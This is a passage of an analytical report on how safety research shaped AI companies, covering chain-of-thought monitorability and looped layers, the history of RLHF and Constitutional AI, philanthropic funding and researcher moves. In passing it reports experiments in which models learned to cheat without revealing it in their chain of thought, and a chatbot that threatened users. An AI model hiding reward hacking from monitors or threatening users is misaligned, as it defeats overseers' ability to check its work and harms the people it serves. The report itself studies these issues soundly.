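The evidence that the norm limited Astra's depth is weaker. OpenAI's safety reason for limiting the loops became public only after criticism. That reason fits the company's earlier behaviour, including its 2024 decision to hide o1's reasoning and Baker and colleagues' experiments, both of which came before the joint paper. If concern for monitorability limited Astra's depth, OpenAI's own researchers may therefore deserve more credit than the industry-wide norm. OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason, since every extra loop requires more computation each time someone uses the model, and the company may have stopped when more loops were no longer worth the expense.

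Nobody had set a red line for OpenAI to break. The joint paper recommended that companies consider monitorability, and the Forum's brief recommended that they prefer certain architectures, all else being equal. Astra still needs to write out long reasoning, so OpenAI could say that it had complied with both. Companies can easily sign a norm this loose, but because it is almost impossible to break, keeping it gives competitors little reassurance. Compliance with a published limit on depth would be easier to check.

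Such a limit on depth might still slow the loss of monitorability without stopping it. If Pachocki is right that most of the decline comes from models getting smarter, they will need to write out less of their reasoning even if their architecture never changes. The system card says that OpenAI "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations, but it doesn't specify the limit.

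## Tracing one method: how human-feedback training became standard

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made models more useful to customers, so it was much easier for developers to accept than keeping a model's reasoning readable, which may require giving up some performance. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017, for simulated robots and video games, and by 2023 it was a standard part of training a chatbot. It is probably the clearest case of safety research changing how leading companies build AI. But the people who worked on it and their critics still disagree about how different things would have been without them.

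### Backflips and video games

Reinforcement learning needs a score to maximise, and many tasks don't come with one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave the example of a robot scrambling an egg. Nobody knows how to turn the robot's sensor readings into a score for how well it does this, and a robot trained on a rough formula may get a high score without doing what people wanted. The researchers linked this problem to wider worries about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values. They also hoped to make reinforcement learning useful for more tasks, so safety was one of two motives from the start.

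They had contractors watch pairs of video clips of the agent's behaviour, each clip one or two seconds long, and pick the better one. A neural network called a reward model learned to predict the contractors' choices, and the agent trained to earn a high predicted reward. As the agent improved, the contractors compared new clips, and the reward model improved too.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched an agent trained on the true score. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, agents matched ordinary reinforcement learning on some games, but the Qbert agent never got past the first level. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, for which no score existed, using 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour.

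The low cost mattered as much as the backflip demonstration. An Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage. Christiano (2023) writes in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that most machine-learning researchers he had talked to before 2017 thought training on human judgements was too expensive to be practical.

Christiano and colleagues said they followed the same basic approach as work from 2012 and 2014 on much simpler problems. Their contribution was to make that approach work with deep learning.

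### How the method works on a language model

The first step is to collect comparisons. A person sees a prompt with two answers and chooses the better one.

The second step is to fit a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, *r*. Training adjusts the model until its numbers predict people's choices as well as possible, using this formula:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*_A) / (exp(*r*_A) + exp(*r*_B))

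Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, and chess ratings use a similar idea. If the reward model gives one summary a score of 2 and another a score of 1, the formula predicts that a person will choose the first about 73% of the time. If people choose it less often, training narrows the gap between the scores. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction.

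In the third step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The full reward includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model:

*R* = *r* − β log(*p*_new / *p*_original)

Here *p*_new and *p*_original are the probabilities that the new and original models would write that answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.4 and the new model has become 20 times as likely as the original to write the first summary. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the penalty is 1.2 and the reward falls from 2 to 0.8. If the second summary's probability hasn't changed, its reward is still 1, so training now favours it.

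The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to what people have judged. On less similar text, it may give high scores to nonsense. Christiano and colleagues had seen a version of this problem in the game Pong. When they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. They dealt with it by collecting new comparisons throughout training. The penalty also keeps the language model from settling on one kind of answer.

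### From summaries to ChatGPT

OpenAI first tried using RLHF for summaries in 2019. The contractors liked summaries that copied sentences from the original, so the model learned to copy. The researchers thought these summaries were poor.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried again with Reddit posts. They gave contractors detailed instructions, answered their questions in a chat room and checked their work. Contractors then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other. In 61% of comparisons, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the contractors' judgments to the ones Reddit users had written, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries.

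The models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, which explained about a third of their advantage over imitation in the 6.7-billion-parameter models. Stiennon and colleagues said that longer-term concerns about misaligned AI partly motivated the work. A summariser's invented facts are easy to spot, but the mistakes of more powerful systems might not be. The team also released its 64,832 comparisons for other researchers to use.

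With *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's alignment team then extended the method from summaries to instructions in general. The team started with GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt. Ranking was an efficient way to collect comparisons, because nine ranked answers give 36 pairs. The reward model had only 6 billion parameters, even when it was used to train a model with 175 billion.

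People preferred answers from the resulting InstructGPT model to those from the original GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. When the models were the same size, people preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of what to do. On tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

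The first of these results reflects how the two models responded to requests, and doesn't mean that the small model knew more or reasoned better. GPT-3 had learned to continue web pages, so it might respond to a question with more questions. The small model usually tried to do what the user had asked, even when the request was harmful. When told to be biased, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

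Ouyang and colleagues wanted to show that a model could be aligned with little extra computation or loss of capability. They worried that companies would prefer unaligned models if alignment made models less capable, a penalty they called an "alignment tax". RLHF did lower scores on some standard tests, but mixing in ordinary next-word training reversed most of the drop. Training the largest InstructGPT model took about 1.6% as much computation as training GPT-3.

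OpenAI used much the same recipe for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

### How it reached other companies

The papers described the method in enough detail for others to copy, and several of the people who had made it work also moved to other organizations. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote both the 2017 and 2020 papers, co-founded Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's work on fine-tuning language models with human feedback, left for DeepMind. Christiano, who had run OpenAI's language-model alignment team (Filan 2021), left in early 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center. Jan Leike had moved from DeepMind to OpenAI. By the end of 2022, Anthropic and DeepMind had both trained assistants with RLHF.

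It is therefore hard to tell how much the papers alone helped the method spread. The failed summaries of 2019 suggest that experience mattered, since the main improvement the following year was in managing contractors. But the comparison formula and the penalty are simple enough to reproduce from a paper, and companies with no obvious ties to the original teams later did so.

### Constitutional AI

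Anthropic soon replaced some of the human judgements with a model's. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave four reasons in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to learn how AI could help with supervision, because people may not be able to supervise every task a very capable model does. They also wanted an assistant that explained its refusals instead of dodging questions. A short list of written principles is easier to inspect than tens of thousands of private judgements. Developers who changed their minds about what they wanted could also rewrite the principles without collecting new data on harm.

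The method has two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request, such as one for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The model then criticises and rewrites its answer four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. Developers train a new model on the rewritten answers.

The second stage is like RLHF, except that a model decides which of two answers is less harmful. Bai and colleagues used 182,831 of these AI judgements and 135,296 human judgements of helpfulness. People also wrote the principles and supplied many of the harmful prompts.

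Contractors who talked to the finished 52-billion-parameter models found that Constitutional AI produced less harmful answers than RLHF at the same level of helpfulness. This comparison was somewhat unfair to RLHF. The contractors were told to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, but the RLHF models had learned from older judgements that often rewarded evasion. Some of the difference may come from better instructions rather than AI judges. Too much training also had odd effects, such as a model that told people asking hostile questions that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

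Both methods are still used within a larger training process. Anthropic lists RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback among its techniques in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In the later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it aims for a model that behaves according to the values in Claude's constitution, and paid workers still help by choosing between outputs. Google DeepMind used human-preference data to train Gemma 4. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it used a constitutional approach for its V3 model in 2024, with the model's own votes as feedback.

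Human and AI preferences now matter most where developers can't check answers automatically, for example in deciding whether a refusal is reasonable.

### The dispute over what it changed

By January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, some people in AI safety thought RLHF had been a mistake. Christiano disagreed. He had always expected the simple version of RLHF to fail eventually, because people can't always judge the consequences of an action, and a model might behave well only until it could get away with something worse. But he thought researchers needed a working basic method before they could study these failures or try more ambitious methods, such as debate between models, which uses many of the same parts as RLHF.

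Christiano also thought the effect on capabilities was small. He argued that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and that companies would have developed it anyway as it became more valuable. He guessed "wildly" that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

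Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind the forum LessWrong, objected in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated ChatGPT's effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He raised his estimate of its impact by half after analysts at the bank UBS calculated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months.

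Christiano replied that ChatGPT became popular because OpenAI had trained it as a conversational assistant and made it easy for many more people to use. He added that the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become and would soon have found out anyway.

The two were closer than they first appeared. Habryka was comparing the $10 billion with total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and Christiano said he could probably accept an increase of 2–5%. Christiano estimated that artificial general intelligence would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, so by his estimate the method brought artificial general intelligence at least one or two months closer. Both estimates were quick guesses in a comment thread, made without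 a detailed model. They also leave out Habryka's other worry, that more companies in the race would make regulation harder.

Another commenter tried to use Christiano's argument against him, saying that his work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and sped up dangerous capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something earlier is itself a difference, and that one has to weigh the harm against the benefits.

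That answer is correct but incomplete, because the same uncertainty applies to the benefits of starting early as well as the harms. If companies would otherwise have had RLHF a year later, safety researchers would have lost at most a year of work on it. The early start was good overall only if the extra time helped safety research more than it helped the companies. This is possible, because OpenAI's researchers studied RLHF for several years before it made much money. However, Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up methods didn't work well with models as weak as GPT-3. He had expected them to become interesting with models about a hundredth of the size they turned out to need. Researchers would therefore have lost less by waiting for better models than he had hoped to gain by starting early.

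### Would simpler fine-tuning have been enough?

Much of the argument depends on what OpenAI would have released without RLHF. The obvious substitute is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model only imitates good answers. This was the first stage of training InstructGPT, and for the largest model it took less than a tenth of the computation used for the full version.

OpenAI's own comparison favours RLHF. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model to one of the same size with only supervised fine-tuning about 73% of the time. They preferred it 78% and 79% of the time to versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on two public collections of language tasks. But InstructGPT had also learned from an extra set of human rankings. A company without RLHF could have spent the money for those rankings on more and better examples to imitate, and Ouyang and colleagues didn't test this alternative. The 73% figure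 also doesn't measure how much better the answers were. A customer might slightly prefer one assistant almost every time and still be willing to pay for the other.

A second comparison comes from two models that OpenAI sold to developers in 2022. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that reviewers had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano had seen tests that found a real but modest difference between them. A user who had tried text-davinci-002 in several conversations found ChatGPT much better. The two developer models may also have differed in their data or in other ways. Because text-davinci-002 also learned from human ratings, the comparison is between training with and without reinforcement learning, rather than with and without human feedback.

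Researchers also tried other ways to use people's opinions. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes an experiment in which people wrote comments on 100 summaries. A model rewrote summaries in line with such comments, and the researchers trained a new model on the best rewrites. Evaluators preferred the new model's summaries to human ones 51% of the time, against 35% for InstructGPT's. With comments on only 100 summaries, the method did better than RLHF on a task where RLHF had first been shown to work. The margin of error was about five points either way, and summarising is a narrower job than being a general assistant.

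The best evidence on the other side may concern bad answers rather than good ones. A company can sell a slightly less helpful assistant, but not one that insults people. Habryka pointed to the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine Bing in February 2023, which threatened and argued with users. He concluded from outsiders' guesses about how Microsoft had trained it that supervised fine-tuning alone didn't give a usable product. Others replied that Microsoft had trained the chatbot badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

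Supervised fine-tuning would probably have produced a popular chatbot, but one that needed more work to keep it from embarrassing its developer. That would have given someone good reason to try training on comparisons. By 2019, other groups had already used human feedback for translation, dialogue and news summaries. The safety researchers' work most likely made RLHF arrive months or a few years earlier, and in a tidier form than companies under commercial pressure would have chosen. Habryka's best counterargument is that no company without ties to the original researchers had built a similar system before ChatGPT. Christiano believed that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, but Schulman also cared about safety, so his interest in the method isn't independent evidence that others would have developed it.

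### Why a success is a poor guide to other methods

RLHF suited companies because it worked on the transformers they already had, added little to the cost of training, and made the product better. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, by contrast, were far too expensive to compete with ordinary ones. In the six-company model described earlier, RLHF is among the designs whose private benefit exceeds their cost, which companies adopt without any agreement or penalty.

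This also makes the researchers' influence harder to establish. The more profitable a method is, the faster it spreads and the more likely it is that someone else would have invented it. A method that companies adopted at a loss would be much better evidence of influence, but we can't tell from RLHF whether research and publication are enough to get companies to adopt one.

The history of RLHF also doesn't show how often companies adopt safety methods. People study it because it succeeded, just as they remember the Canadian institute that backed neural networks. Step-by-step supervision of reasoning also had safety arguments and good early results, but companies mostly chose to reward final answers. A fairer test would start with a list of the safety methods researchers proposed in, say, 2017, and count how many are in use at any company now.

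## Money and careers: philanthropic grants and the movement of researchers

Safety researchers outside the AI companies mostly depend on a handful of philanthropic funders, so grant records are a fairly direct guide to which ideas funders would support. Most of the money for technical research has gone to studying the language models that companies already build, and very little to building other kinds of AI.

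### Who gives, and how much

The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Longterm Wiki (2026) repeats an outside analyst's estimate that it gave about $336 million to AI safety between 2017 and 2024, roughly 12% of its giving.

The sums have since grown quickly. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed as much in August 2026 alone as in all of 2025. Technical research accounted for $46 million of the total in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025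 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking grants, estimates what the other funders give. Its largest entries are:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
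| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |

Including the smaller funders, the total is roughly $540 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. Some of these figures are guesses (Longview's for 2026 is double what it gave in the first half of the year), and a few grants are counted twice because one funder gave money to another. The totals also include policy work, which isn't directly connected to how anyone builds a model.

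### Sixteen areas, three areas, two areas

Grants for technical research fall roughly into three groups. Some pay for testing existing language models, monitoring them or working out what happens inside them. Others pay for theory and methods meant to apply to any paradigm. The rest pay for building a different kind of system.

*Request for Proposals* (2025) best shows what Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, wanted, because the funder ranked its interests before it saw the applications. The request offered about $40 million over five months and listed 21 research areas. On one reasonable sorting, 16 of them concern existing language models, three could apply to any paradigm, and two would change how models are built. The eight areas that Open Philanthropy starred as favourites all concern existing models.

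One of the two areas about new designs was "more transparent architectures". Open Philanthropy set a high bar for it and encouraged applicants with other ideas to choose another area. It suggested moving much more of a model's reasoning into the chain of thought, or replacing part of the internal calculation with questions in ordinary language. The resulting model didn't have to compete with leading models, but it had to be about as good as Pythia, a family of small open models from 2023. The other area, "externalizing reasoning", covered models that can do very little in one pass through their layers but much more when they write at length. Open Philanthropy was therefore offering to fund work on models with low opaque serial depth several months before the joint paper of July 2025 recommended that companies protect readable reasoning.

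Funders have a good argument for putting most of their money into existing models. If very powerful AI arrives within a few years, companies will probably build it with something close to today's design, and a new design may take longer than that to mature. But if every funder reasons this way, no alternative will be ready should the current design prove too hard to align. Open Philanthropy also admitted that its list leaned towards areas its evaluators already knew. This is a mild version of the problem that Dotan and Milli found in the history of deep learning, where people judged rival approaches by the standards of the leading one.

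Grants for new architectures are even rarer than the call suggests. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $100,000 to FAR AI, a safety research organisation, for a project led by Alex Tamkin to develop a more interpretable alternative to the transformer. Longterm Wiki's *Transparent Architectures* sorts grants by subject and lists no other in this category. Later that year Tamkin and two colleagues published *Codebook Features*, a method that makes a neural network pass its internal states through a limited set of codes. It modifies existing transformers rather than replacing them. Tamkin later joined Anthropic.

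According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), FAR AI secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, mainly for other purposes: to expand its research on frontier models and bring people into the field.

Some of the larger or more telling grants sort as follows:

| Main purpose | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Study existing models | Redwood Research, over two years from 2026 | More than $70 million |
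| Study existing models | David Bau's interpretability research at Northeastern University | $562,128 |
| Work on any paradigm | Resolution, 2026 | Up to $160 million |
| Work on any paradigm | Jacob Tsimerman's institute for mathematicians, 2026 | $10 million to start |
| Build a different design | LawZero, from several donors, by August 2025 | More than $35 million |
| Build a different design | FAR AI, 2023 | $100,000 |

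Resolution is the hardest of these to classify. Geoffrey Irving, one of the early researchers on human feedback, leads it, and its grant is the largest Coefficient Giving has made for AI safety. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a mix of alignment theory and experiments. $52 million of the grant depends on hiring and computing needs. The theory might apply to any design, but most of the experiments will presumably use transformers, because those are the models available. Resolution also rules out large training runs, so it won't produce a competing paradigm itself.

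The totals are also uncertain. For 2024, an outside analysis quoted by Longterm Wiki found $28 million in recorded technical safety grants, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks. Coefficient Giving's own total for that year is $46 million. The difference may come from unlisted grants or from different definitions of technical safety, but either way it makes any precise percentage for the three groups unreliable. The $18 million gap could also include a grant for a new architecture, but a well-funded attempt to replace the transformer would probably have led to a known paper or model by now, so the third group is unlikely to be much larger than it looks.

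The other funders don't change this conclusion much. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Twelve people recommended grants in its 2025 round. The fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) puts the expected total at $34.92 million. Tallinn's priorities include data-centre certification, speed limits and off-switches, which would restrict AI of any design.

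Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, offered grants in 2026 that could reach $5 million or more for work on understanding, predicting and controlling frontier systems. Its research agenda includes the question of how architecture affects what a model learns. The agenda treats architecture as something to study, but the findings could help someone choose a safer architecture.

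### LawZero's backers

The main exception is LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, which is trying to build an AI without goals of its own. It launched with nearly $30 million from donors including Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) reported that Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months with a staff of 15. The Gates Foundation then added an undisclosed amount, which took the total above $35 million, according to Hemmadi's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (2025). In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources.

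The funders who mostly pay for the study of existing models were also willing to fund a different design when Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in the field, proposed it. He could probably have found some money elsewhere. But most of his first donors had a record of funding AI safety, and it is hard to name an ordinary investor who would have wanted a system designed not to act.

Investors fund new paradigms when they expect to profit. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, has long argued that language models are a poor route to human-level intelligence. His company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, raised $1.03 billion before it was three months old, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). That is about 30 times what LawZero had raised by August 2025. If the transformer is replaced, commercial investors will therefore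 probably have more say than philanthropists in what replaces it.

### A ratio of 120 to 1

OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to *Financial Times* figures reported by the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *IPO前“烧钱”不停，曝OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026). That was about 121 times the $157 million that Coefficient Giving gave in technical safety grants that year.

This compares the largest funder with only one company. Coefficient's grants have grown a great deal since, but so has company spending. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses were $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026), although part of that probably went on serving customers. Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion.

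The ratio is less discouraging for a funder who wants to study existing models than for one who wants to change the paradigm. Companies have already paid to build the existing models, and a researcher can test one for the price of using it.

Most of the cost of developing a new paradigm comes from the failed experiments that precede the final training run. An Nvidia H100 chip performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training and rents for roughly $2 an hour, so a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 operations. Coefficient Giving could afford such a run, but it would buy a single attempt at a design that nobody yet knows how to train well, while the companies have spent years and many billions of dollars learning how to train transformers.

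Philanthropic money is probably better suited to the early, cheap part of the work. Christiano and colleagues' first experiments with human feedback were cheap, and companies later paid to apply the method to much larger models. A grant for a new architecture could work the same way if researchers used it to show, on a small model, that the design was easier to monitor and nearly as efficient as existing designs. Companies would then need their own reason to scale it up. If the design benefited only the public, the funder would have to find the money to scale it up or persuade a government to require its use.

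### Paying for critics

Funders can also influence companies by paying people to criticise them. Coefficient Giving helped Redwood Research get started and gave it $36 million in November 2025. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that Redwood "clearly would not exist" without philanthropy. Berger has an interest in saying so, but critics of AI companies have few other sources of income, since money from the companies would make their criticism less credible.

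Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, was one of the main critics of GPT-6 Astra's looped layers. OpenAI would probably have disclosed something about the model's depth even without his criticism, because several people with no connection to Redwood made similar complaints. Redwood's proposal for verified reports of opaque serial depth was more distinctive, but by early December none of the leading companies appeared to have committed to it.

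### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy once tried to influence a developer from the inside. In March 2017 it recommended a three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected the main benefits to come from the partnership rather than the money. Karnofsky later said the seat allowed Open Philanthropy to help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early stage.

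Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI was larger than all of its other AI safety grants at the time combined, according to Hoffman's *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017). That October, Open Philanthropy gave one-eighth as much, $3.75 million over three years, to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worked on mathematical theory meant to apply to any sufficiently capable agent (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2017). Hoffman argued that OpenAI, which already had wealthy backers, gained more from the endorsement than from the money.

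A participant in the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* gives a friendlier account but agrees with Hoffman on one point. The participant says Sam Altman would have been happy to have Open Philanthropy join but didn't much mind if it declined. If so, the grant had little effect on whether OpenAI survived, and most of its influence had to come through the board.

The board seat gave Karnofsky some influence, as he was one of only four directors OpenAI listed in early 2018, after Elon Musk's departure. Christiano and colleagues published their work on human feedback in June 2017, three months after the grant. But Christiano and Amodei were already at OpenAI before the grant and had been advising Open Philanthropy on technical questions, so their research more likely encouraged the grant than resulted from it.

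The other development was OpenAI's move from robotics and video games to large language models while Karnofsky was on the board. In their accounts of that move, neither Pachocki nor Anthropic says the board took part in the decision. Boards usually deal with money, executives and corporate structure, and seldom with technical choices such as whether a network should be recurrent.

The forum participant says Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on safety and governance, and thinks it is hard to establish what difference any single board member makes. Karnofsky's encouragement could have had effects that left no record. But no technical choice can be traced to the grant, and he left the board in 2021, before ChatGPT and the later decisions about reasoning models.

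### The size of the field and the training programmes

Grants also bring people into the field. Stephen McAleese counted safety researchers organisation by organisation and estimated that about 300 were working on technical problems in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. The number is probably a good deal higher now, given how fast funding has grown. The count depends heavily on definitions, because someone who trains a model to follow instructions could count as a safety researcher at one company and a product engineer at another.

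Many new researchers come through ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which pairs them with experienced mentors. Open Philanthropy gave it $250,000 in 2019, when it was a student side project, and its first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people, and accepts 4–7% of applicants. It reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger, whose wife works at MATS, says alumni make up a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes.

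A programme that rejects more than nine applicants in ten chooses people who might well have succeeded without it. If 80 of its 100 graduates work in safety but 60 of them would have done so anyway, the programme has added only 20 people to the field. If the number of jobs is fixed, it may have added nobody and only changed who got hired. But Berger says that by early 2025 shortages of funding and talent were the main limits on technical safety research, which suggests that trained people could find useful work once there was money to pay them.

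Coefficient Giving continues to spend heavily on recruitment, including $50 million over two years for Kairos, an organisation that supports university groups and other ways into the field. Employers largely determine what researchers work on. Someone hired to make a company's next model safer has to work on the model the company is building. Higher pay also draws people to the companies. Berger notes that some of the people Coefficient tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year there. Resolution pays well above normal non-profit salaries but says it can't match the value of the shares that companies offer.

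### Leaving OpenAI

The most consequential move so far came in late 2020 and early 2021, when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. They included Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's head of research, Tom Brown, who had led the engineering of GPT-3, and Jared Kaplan, who had worked on the scaling laws behind it. Anthropic announced its first funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021. Tallinn led it, and the other investors included Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic). People and organisations behind four of today's main safety funders helped to start Anthropic as investors rather than donors.

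Anthropic then built transformers and trained them with human feedback, which was unsurprising because its founders already knew that design. The company did change some features of this approach, as with Constitutional AI, and it gave Chris Olah, another founder, a place to build a large interpretability team. OpenAI might have done less of this work if the founders had all stayed. But the clearest result of the split was a second company building the same kind of system, and probably a faster race between the two.

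OpenAI lost another group of safety researchers in 2024. In July 2023 it had set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to align AI much smarter than people. It had promised the team a large share of its computing power. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and joined Anthropic within weeks. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence.

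OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to build an AI that could do alignment research, using the same kinds of model as the rest of the company. The end of the team was a serious loss for safety research at OpenAI, but it didn't stop work on an alternative paradigm, because the team had not been pursuing one. Some of the research most relevant to design came later, from team members who stayed. Leo Gao led the work on weight-sparse transformers, and Bowen Baker led the experiments showing that models can learn to cheat without revealing it in their chain of thought.

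The departures may not explain OpenAI's later decision to loop Astra's layers. That decision came more than two years afterward, and Pachocki, who took over from Sutskever as chief scientist in May 2024, has argued for keeping models' reasoning readable. It would help to know whether Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which had no similar exodus, are looping layers too, but neither has said.

Sutskever's was the only one of these moves meant to lead to a substantially different technical approach, and Safe Superintelligence has said little about that approach. The other moves mostly changed who built transformers and how carefully they built them.

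Anthropic's founding may yet affect other paradigms by making its staff rich. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that philanthropic assets would grow by $370 billion, mainly through the planned stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. If donors gave away a tenth of that each year, they would be giving roughly twice what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025. Much of this money will go to other causes, and Berger says Coefficient has "basically no idea" how much it will receive. Even a small part of it would pay for several serious attempts at a different design, but the donors and the OpenAI Foundation will get their wealth from companies whose value currently depends on the transformer.

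## Usage counts: open models and tools as the material of research

Most grants for technical safety research pay people to study models that already exist. Few of these researchers can train a large model themselves, and anyone who wants to study a model's internals needs its weights, so they depend on what other people release. Some models and tools become defaults that researchers use unless they have a reason not to. Whoever supplies these defaults may influence which designs the field comes to understand. The evidence that this also changes which designs companies build is much weaker.

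### How a release becomes a default

An open-weight model is free, and researchers can keep a copy for as long as they like. For *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026), Dong, Locatelli and colleagues searched 74,029 papers on language processing published between 2018 and June 2026. They found 7,067 that used at least one closed model its provider had since shut down, so nobody can rerun those experiments through an official service.

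Researchers also need results they can compare. A new method is easier to judge on a model that others have already studied in detail. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses four models, chosen partly for their prominence in the field. One is GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It is much weaker than the other three and may work differently inside, but researchers know it well, and each new study of it gives others another reason to use it.

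Software also influences which models researchers study. Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens in 2022, after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team and finding little open software for examining a model's internals. Its main features follow Garcon, an internal tool built by Anthropic's researchers. With TransformerLens, a researcher can record a model's internal states, replace one and see how the answer changes. The ARENA tutorials, a practical introduction to the field, use it, so newcomers start on the models it supports.

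Research tools can favour one architecture. For years, TransformerLens's developers had to rewrite every new model to fit a single transformer implementation. Larson, who now maintains the library, says in *TransformerLens 3.0* (2026) that support for new models lagged behind the field as a result. The version released in April 2026 wraps each model's original code instead. It handles 48 architectures, while version 2.0 began with about two dozen model families. But Larson describes its support for Mamba, the best-known alternative to the transformer, as a rough proof of concept. The library's standard checks don't cover Mamba because they have what the library's documentation calls "transformer-shaped assumptions".

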